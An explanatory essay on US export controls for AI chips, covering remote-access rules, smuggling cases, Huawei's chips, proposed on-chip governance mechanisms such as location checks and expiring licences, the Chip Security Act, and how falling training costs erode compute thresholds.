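A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to use one in another country. It can send a program and data over the internet to a chip in Malaysia, for example, and receive the results without any hardware crossing the Chinese border. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened.

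In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases holding 60 hard drives of training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a data centre there. The engineers planned to train a model on the servers and carry the weights home.

BIS had long advised companies that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance and adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. BIS acted without the bill, issuing an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that took effect on 19 November 2026.

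The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give access to more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Sites that share work over a network count together towards this threshold. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that data centres already serving these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale.

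The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier for 8-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s would take more than five years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 in 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which would take 750 chips about five months. The limit therefore still permits a training run that was close to the frontier two years earlier, although it blocks a current frontier run.

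The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. These systems run on the same chips as language models, so a data centre operator can use the exemption only if it knows what its customer is computing.

Lawyers also dispute how much of this is new. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already barred exporting chips to third countries for rental to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier deployments contestable. In May 2025, BIS warned only that training a model for a Chinese company was a "red flag" for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That warning would have had little purpose if the rental was already illegal, which also counts against BIS's claim.

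### Smuggling

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips, and outsiders can observe little of the trade. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the lowest figure is about five times the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3, though smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers.

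The Financial Times concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. It based this estimate on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. The estimate could be too high, because contracts may double-count chips that dealers sell to one another, or too low, because the newspaper may have seen only part of the market.

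Court cases give firmer numbers for individual schemes:

- A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at the H100's price of $34,000. Workers in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.
- In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of misleading suppliers about who would use their servers. The wider case involved transactions of about $390 million.
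- In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two people in California with sending H100s and RTX 4090s to China through other countries.
- In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with an American server maker. They alleged a scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China.

Only the Texas case in this list had produced guilty pleas when prosecutors announced it. Successful prosecutions show that officials can catch smugglers, but they give little indication of how many get through. Chips are valuable for their size, and BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia when Grunewald and Fist wrote.

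### What DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on

DeepSeek's V3 attracted attention because it performed nearly as well as leading American models, although the company put the cost of the final training run at only $5.6 million. By the rule of thumb for training compute, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a tenth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token.

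The H800s that DeepSeek used were legal to export until October 2023. Their slow links to other chips were supposed to make them worse for training. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing communication, and arranged the work so that most of the data moved while the chip was calculating. This workaround used some computing capacity and required a good deal of engineering, but the link limit did not prevent the training run.

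An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had also obtained large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. The official gave no public evidence for these allegations. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, also reported using H800s to train Kimi K2, its open-weight model of July 2025. The model has 32 billion active parameters, and training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the same as V3. Moonshot did not disclose where the chips were or how it obtained them.

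These two models are better evidence about the 2022 rule, which allowed the H800, than about the stricter rule that followed, though they are often cited as proof that the controls failed. Chips last for years, so a company that bought H800s in 2023 could still train a competitive model on them in 2025. Export limits affect companies only when they need to replace their chips or buy more.

### Chinese chips

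Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 of them that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

Much of the difference comes from old stock. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies for companies that secretly passed them to Huawei. Each Huawei 910C contains two dies, so this stock could yield up to a million chips without any Chinese-made dies. SemiAnalysis expected HBM to become the bottleneck once Huawei used up the memory it had imported before the ban.

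Counting chips also overstates Chinese capacity, because each Ascend is slower than Nvidia's newest products. Chris McGuire, a former American official who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's output that year had about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall to 2 per cent by 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster.

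Developers can train large models on Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2025, Huawei used about 6,000 of the chips to train a model with 718 billion parameters. Other companies have found it difficult. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. It kept the Ascend chips for inference.

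### Delay and substitution

Most of the evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers concerns how much computing power they have. In Epoch AI's 2025 database of AI supercomputers, which covered only a minority of the world's machines, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China about 15 per cent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

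Chinese companies trail American ones by less in AI models than in hardware. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Supporters of the controls say the lag would have been shorter without them. Opponents say a seven-month lag does not justify the lost sales. Neither side can observe what Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips, and American companies might have led even without the controls because they spent far more.

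The other reading is that the controls sped up the growth of a Chinese chip industry. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS answered that it shared the concern about disadvantaging American companies. In May 2025 Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50. Nvidia had a large financial interest in that conclusion, but the customers it lost did need another supplier.

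China was already funding its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, including through a large state investment fund set up in 2014. But while Nvidia's chips were freely available, Chinese AI companies had little reason to accept slower processors and rewrite their software for them. The controls increased demand for Chinese chips by making these companies customers of Huawei. They did much less to help Huawei fill the orders, because the limits on lithography machines and memory restrict how many chips Chinese factories can make.

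The controls reduce China's supply of AI chips now, but they also increase the money and talent that go into replacing that supply later. How long the controls limit supply depends mainly on China's progress in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. That would be six to eight years after the first controls, and mass production would come later still.

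## Graphics cards built to refuse a task

Export controls limit who may buy a chip, but they give governments little control over what the buyer does with it. Some engineers and lawmakers therefore want to build restrictions into the chip itself, so that it reports its location or slows down when its owner uses it for a forbidden task. Nvidia sold gaming cards in 2021 and 2022 that slowed down in this way. By then, programmers had long argued about whether such a restriction could work.

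### Doctorow's argument

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk at a hackers' conference in Berlin, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except an unwanted one. He thought a computer was more like a wheel than a car. Lawmakers can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car, but nobody would ask for a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. Lawmakers, he said, apply to computers a rule of thumb that works for most machines, and assume that the maker can leave out a forbidden program just as a carmaker can leave out the phone.

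In his view, companies that try to sell a restricted computer end up selling an ordinary one with extra software that watches the owner and blocks certain actions. He called the result "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". His main example was Sony, which released six million music CDs containing a program that hid itself from the computer's owner and stopped other programs from reading the songs.

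Doctorow also explained why copy protection kept failing. Defeating it took skill, but one skilled person could package the workaround as a small program for everyone else to use. The protection still inconvenienced paying customers.

Rice's theorem partly supports Doctorow, since it rules out a perfect test for forbidden programs, but an imperfect test may be enough for a manufacturer. Games consoles run only programs their maker has approved, and several have resisted tampering for years. That approach suits a machine whose owner rarely wants to write software. AI developers write new programs every day, so a chipmaker would have to either approve each one or find a way to recognise the forbidden task.

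### Nvidia's mining limiter

Ethereum is a network that runs a digital currency, ether. Until 2022, its "miners" competed to add the next batch of transactions and earn new ether. They ran one number after another through a fixed calculation until a result met the network's target. Graphics cards were good at this, and when the price of ether rose in late 2020, miners bought cards that were already scarce.

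On 18 February 2021 Nvidia announced that its next gaming card, the $329 RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half the speed it was capable of. The card went on sale a week later. Nvidia wanted gamers to be able to buy the card, and offered miners a separate line with no video output. This also benefited Nvidia, because miners could not later resell those cards to gamers in competition with its new ones. In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080.

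Software can in principle identify the task a chip is running because different tasks use the chip's parts in different proportions. Each attempt at Ethereum mining read 128 bytes from each of 64 practically random places in a table of more than 4 gigabytes, or 8,192 bytes in all. The RTX 3060 can read 360 billion bytes a second, so its memory allowed about 44 million attempts a second. A mining card therefore read its memory in an almost random order, at close to full speed, for weeks. A game's demands change from frame to frame, and it uses drawing circuits that mining leaves idle. If a chip counts how often each part is used, its software can compare the totals with a known pattern and slow the chip when they match. Nvidia said that its software detected specific attributes of the mining calculation, but did not publish which ones.

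The limit did not hold for long. In March 2021 Nvidia released a test version of its software that lifted the limit on some RTX 3060 cards. It withdrew the software, but people had already made copies. By August, outside programmers had recovered about 70 per cent of full mining speed on the newer cards. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, they restored all of it. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which participants put up currency as a deposit, so the limiter no longer served a purpose.

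Nvidia's limiter made the cards less attractive to miners for much of the shortage, but there is little sign that it ended the shortage. Cards sold well above their list prices throughout 2021 and became cheaper in 2022 as the price of ether fell.

Ethereum mining was also unusually easy to recognise, because every miner had to do the same calculation or the rest of the network would reject the answer. A miner could change how the card did the calculation, but not the calculation itself. An AI developer can change the neural network's design, the number format, the batch size and the division of work among chips, and still end up with a good model.

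### Controls proposed for AI chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a chip feature that reports or limits where or how the chip's owner uses it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they are to use. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working prototype or product, and engineers could build a "near-term" one without new research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Ansari took the grades from published work and did not test any chips.

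| Mechanism | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Signed reports of use | Requires R&D |
| Licences that expire | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative inside the chip; near-term as an outside limit on cluster size |
| Recognition of training | Currently deployable with a cooperative operator; near-term against evasion |

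**Location.** Modern data-centre GPUs can prove their identity with a secret key, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so the time t between question and answer sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ c × t / 2,

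where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km away, so the chip cannot be there. The true radius is smaller still, because light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its full speed.

The check can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot prove that someone has smuggled it, because a busy network can also delay the answer. In a country that borders China, such as Vietnam, the server would have to be close to the chip to rule out that the chip is in China. The check also does not identify the user, so a chip in Malaysia passes even if a Chinese company is renting it. And if someone extracts a chip's key, another machine can answer in the chip's place.

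Location checks are cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s. Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

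The H100 has counters for operations, memory reads and link traffic, and a protected area with a key that the factory burns into the chip. A future chip could use both to sign a statement that, for example, a training run had stayed below 10^26 operations, without revealing the model's weights. The statement would cover only the chips that took part in the reporting, so an inspector would also need a register of chips to know whether the developer had left any out.

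Engineers designed the H100's counters for debugging, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants a false reading. According to Ansari, the protected areas on current GPUs do not work across several GPUs, and a frontier training run uses many thousands. Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will remove this limit. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from similar protected areas in Intel's processors.

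**Expiring licences.** A licence that expires would let a government act against a chip without knowing where it is. The chip would hold an allowance that runs down as it works, and only a signed message from the licensing authority could renew it. In a scheme described by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, a GPU without a valid licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal speed, so a 100-day training run would take about 27 years.

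One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each independently controlling some essential function, so that an owner could not disable the system at a single point. Each circuit would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would use less than 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. But Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop controls built into the chip, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Chips already sold would not have these controls.

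A licence also doesn't limit what the chip computes. The main political problem is that whoever controls renewals could shut down another country's data centres. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before a chip stops working, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

The Commerce Department has asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second on communication between a chip and any chip outside an approved group. At that speed, one link would take 13.5 minutes to carry the 810 gigabytes that a training step of Llama 3.1 405B involves in the simplest arrangement. But if the limit applies to each chip separately, a group of 256 chips could divide the data among 256 links and finish in about 3 seconds. To slow training, the approved groups would then have to be small, which would also hamper weather forecasting and other scientific work.

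Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop frontier training but allow legitimate large-scale computing. DeepSeek's engineers had already worked around the H800's slower links between chips, and developers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

Distinguishing training from inference comes closest to what the mining limiter did. During training, chips exchange gradients after every step, which makes network traffic rise and fall in a regular rhythm, and they often draw high power for weeks. Inference produces no gradients, and its load depends on how many people are using the model. In research that Ansari cites, a classifier used measurements of power, network traffic and memory to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. However, it separated training from computing in general rather than from inference specifically, and nobody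 has systematically tested such classifiers against developers who disguise their work.

Even a classifier that was 95 per cent accurate would make too many mistakes for an automatic penalty. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are large training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 5 per cent of each group. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs. An inspector could follow up 60 alarms, but a chip that slowed down at every alarm would mostly penalise customers who were not doing large training runs. The boundary between training and inference is also less clear than it was, because much of reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, consists of inference. The model generates many answers, and a program then adjusts the weights according to how good they were.

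### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on these mechanisms, is meant to reveal whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination, for example through smuggling. It would not make a chip refuse any task. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, including the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips.

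The original bill required location verification, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House that June, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The term includes regular audits at the customer's site, statements by a trusted company that it can account for every chip, and location checks through a landmark server. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. But the amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, physical changes to the chip for location checks,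 or any mechanism in chips that their makers neither design nor market for AI data centres. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (May 2026) estimated that running the scheme would take ten additional staff and cost the government $12 million by 2031. The estimate leaves out most of what chipmakers and their customers would spend.

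In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that a Georgetown University research centre concluded in September 2026 that these checks were the cheapest permitted method.

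On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a data centre has and where they are. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, which cites TechCrunch, the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself.

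Three days later Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, according to Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

### Nvidia's objection and the difference between chips

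Nvidia mainly objects to controls that the owner cannot switch off. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building kill switches and back doors into chips would help hackers and hostile governments, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Hospitals and banks use the same processors as AI laboratories, so a flaw in the control could let an attacker control all of them. Reber accepted optional software that the owner controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in objecting, because Chinese regulators had just questioned it about possible back doors in its H20 chip.

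This objection is strongest against expiring licences, which let an outside authority stop a working chip. It is weaker against a location check that only responds to a server, although any added software may contain flaws. Nvidia's own mining limiter slowed one task and gave nobody remote control of the card, so it is not a close precedent for a kill switch.

Supporters of built-in controls can reply that the limiter was a poor test, because data-centre chips are fewer, more expensive and easier to inspect than gaming cards. An H100 cost about 100 times as much as an RTX 3060, so a check that costs a few dollars per chip adds little to its price. Nvidia could not inspect cards in its customers' homes, but a large data centre has a known address and an owner who could lose a business. Ansari therefore argues that a chip need not withstand every attack if tampering leaves evidence an inspector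 can find. If a company has altered 1 per cent of the chips at a large site, an inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05.

The reply is stronger for controls in hardware than for controls in software. One program could defeat a software check on every chip of the same model, as happened with the mining limiter. If owners have to open and alter each chip, someone else's success helps them little. The Chip Security Act's June text does not direct the Commerce Department to require physical changes for location checks, so a lot would depend on audits.

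Audits depend on access to the site. Servers with Nvidia chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and in November 2026 their Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. An audit in Malaysia could have shown that the servers were missing, but it could not have stopped them from running in Shanghai. An expiring licence could have stopped them. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect.

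## The falling cost of training GPT-2

Controls on AI chips limit how much computation a buyer can do, but the computation needed to train a given model falls every year. The best-documented case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Programmers have since trained equivalent models many times and published the resources each attempt took.

OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released smaller versions in stages. In August 2019 two recent computer-science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and put it online. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

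### From $43,000 to $40

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, publishes *nanochat*, a free program for training a small chatbot from scratch (Karpathy, 2025). He also keeps a public list of the fastest training runs that match GPT-2. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he says OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 an hour per chip, that cost about $43,000.

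Karpathy judges "as good as GPT-2" by a score called CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Each test is adjusted for guessing:

score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

On a test with four options, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25 and a score of zero, while an accuracy of 0.44 gives a score of about 0.25. A new model has to beat GPT-2's average score of 0.2565 over the 22 tests. Under the rules described by Mintlify, which hosts documentation for the project, time spent evaluating the model doesn't count toward the training time. A change must also work for models of other sizes, which discourages tricks that help only with this target.

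| Run | Hardware | Hours | Cost | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $43,000 | 0.2565 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100s | 12 | $288 | Slightly above GPT-2 |
| 29 January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 | $73 | 0.2585 |
| 5 February 2026 | 8 H100s | 2.76 | $66 | 0.2602 |
| 4 March 2026 | 8 H100s | 2.02 | $48 | 0.2571 |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 H100s | 1.65 | $40 | 0.2626 |

The cost of training GPT-2 has fallen about 1,100-fold in seven years, or 2.7-fold a year. The costs since 2025 assume a rent of $24 an hour for a machine with eight H100s. The October figures come from Willison (2025). RepoPilot, an automatic guide to published code, dates the newest record to 14 March, and that record was still the last entry in June. According to Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*, an AI agent found the changes behind the record by trying ideas on small models that took five minutes to train.

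These prices cover only the successful run, not the experiments before it. They also depend on access to data-centre chips. In *nanochat d24 base champion*, a programmer describes training a model for about 465 hours on one gaming card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The model reached 59 per cent of GPT-2's score.

A slightly larger budget buys a much better model. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) reports training a 3.8-billion-parameter model in 43 hours on eight rented B200s, the generation of Nvidia chip after the H100. The $998 model scored 0.384 on CORE, compared with 0.310 for Karpathy's own $1,000 model. By the rule of thumb for training compute, Vergnes's run took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, far below any legal threshold.

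### Hardware, methods and data

Some of the saving on GPT-2 comes from cheaper chips. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, which compounds to about 9.5-fold between February 2019 and October 2025. Karpathy's October run was 149 times cheaper than OpenAI's, so better methods and data would account for the remaining factor of about 16. Since then he has used the same chips at the same assumed rent, so the further 7.3-fold saving has come from the software and the training text.

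| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware, 2019 to October 2025 | 9.5 |
| Methods and data together, 2019 to October 2025 | 16 |
| Mostly methods, October 2025 to March 2026 | 5.3 |
| A new dataset, March 2026 | 1.4 |
| Whole saving | About 1,100 |

The hardware factor comes from a general trend, not a comparison of these particular machines, so the true split could easily differ by a factor of two.

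The effect of data is clearest in the record of 4 March. Karpathy and another contributor replaced the training text with ClimbMix, a collection from Nvidia, and the time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a gain of about 1.4-fold. The real gain may be a little smaller, because the new model beat GPT-2 by a smaller margin than the previous one did. To make ClimbMix, Nvidia had sorted web pages into clusters and used small models to find which mixture of clusters worked best for training. OpenAI's text in 2019 came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Better text therefore probably explains part of the 16-fold saving too, but measuring that part would require running the new program on the old text.

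In another contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers train a model to the level of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The hardware is fixed, so speedups come from better methods alone. According to METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speedup.

The changes are mostly small and technical. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists several, including 8-bit arithmetic in the final layer, limits on how much earlier text the model uses when processing each token, and Muon, a rule for adjusting weights that evens out the size of the adjustment in different directions. The volunteers had reached 3 minutes by January 2025, a 15-fold speedup in their first eight months. Over the next fourteen months, they achieved a further speedup of about 2-fold.

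Finding these improvements takes work, although they are free to use. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1 per cent of speedup. Halving the training time takes about 70 such steps, so at that rate it would cost roughly $175,000.

### Three times a year or sixty

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers usually count better data as part of it, because improvements in data and methods are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement may come from data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name.

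The standard estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. They started with a formula for a model's error in predicting text,

error = E + A / N^a + B / D^b,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and E is the error that remains however large both become. They treated better methods as a steady yearly increase in N and D, and looked for the rate that best fitted published results. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which means it fell about threefold a year.

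Aaron Scher reached a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He estimated that the training compute needed for a given ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year, based on a line fitted through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had used the least training compute for their level of ability.

The two estimates differ in what they hold fixed and which stages of training they count. Ho and colleagues fixed the error in predicting text and counted only the first stage of training. Scher fixed scores on tests of ability and included post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. Post-training can raise test scores substantially without improving the prediction of ordinary text. In the LessWrong comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*,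 one reader argues that the figure is too high for catch-up progress in general, partly because developers tune their models for popular tests and test questions can leak into the training data.

Measured progress also depends on the level of ability chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an earlier study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 network had fallen 44-fold. An easier target would have made progress look slower, because early methods could reach it with a little more compute. Early methods might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard enough target, and nearly all the improvement would then seem to come from algorithms.

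Some methods save more on large runs than on small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from the period that Ho's group had studied. Their small experiments, combined with figures from other research, accounted for less than a 100-fold saving, while Ho's estimate implied about 22,000-fold. Most of the explained saving came from replacing older networks with transformers, and this advantage grew with the size of the run. For example, if a method's advantage grows with the tenth root of compute, a 2-fold saving at the scale of nanochat's GPT-2 run, about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, becomes almost 9-fold at 10^26 FLOP.

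Without the hardware savings, the cost of training GPT-2 fell only about twofold a year. The decline may have been modest because OpenAI had already used a transformer in 2019, so the later runs did not gain from that change, and because those runs were all small. METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion.

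A rate of 60-fold a year cannot have held for long. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At 60-fold a year, someone could have matched it at the end of 2025 with less than 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or a fifth of the compute in Vergnes's $998 run. No known model has matched GPT-4 with anywhere near so little compute. At threefold a year, matching it would have taken about 10^24 FLOP, which is much more believable. Scher's figure makes more sense as the rate at which the compute needed for some newly reached abilities falls in their first year or two.

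Several other estimates fall near the lower end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Ho's result with a guess of fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold estimate based on the prices of open models. The price-based estimate gives Ho's result only limited support, because the price of running a model is a different quantity from the compute used to train it. Epoch AI considers a several-fold yearly fall well supported and a tenfold fall possible, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

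### What happens to a compute threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP today, the American reporting threshold of 2023. If the requirement falls r-fold each year, the time until it reaches 10^24 is

t = ln(100) / ln(r) years.

| Yearly fall | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 16-fold | 20 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
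| 60-fold | 13.5 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

A training run of 10^24 FLOP uses less than a third of the compute DeepSeek reported for V3. A foreign data centre is allowed to rent up to about 750 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, and these could finish the run in about 20 days at the efficiency assumed earlier.

After 4.2 years at the slower rate, a regulator would have to apply the rule to every run above 10^24, most of them probably harmless, to keep covering the same capability. A threshold kept at 10^26 would be easy to administer but would miss the capability that justified it. Regulators faced a similar choice over export limits on supercomputers when ordinary machines exceeded those limits, although the main cause there was faster hardware. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem here too. If chips also give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, the cost of the capability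 falls 4.2-fold a year, and a 100-fold fall takes 3.2 years instead of 4.2.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Better methods help large developers too. A company that learns to train last year's model with a third of the compute will usually still spend its whole budget and get a better model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, and that better methods multiply this by 2.8. Together, these increase "effective compute", the amount of computation that would have been needed with the old methods, 14-fold a year. A developer with a fixed budget gains only from cheaper hardware and better methods, which together give about a 3.9-fold increase a year.

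The leader's advantage in effective compute therefore grows without limit under these assumptions. In practice the gap could widen faster, because frontier companies keep some methods secret. A threshold set relative to the current frontier would still cover the leaders every year but miss older capabilities that have become cheap.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that a growing advantage in compute eventually brings very little advantage in results. Their argument rests on a formula for the error in predicting text,

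error = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155,

where C is effective compute. No amount of compute brings the error below 1.7, because human text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the error above that floor, so the same multiple buys a smaller improvement each time.

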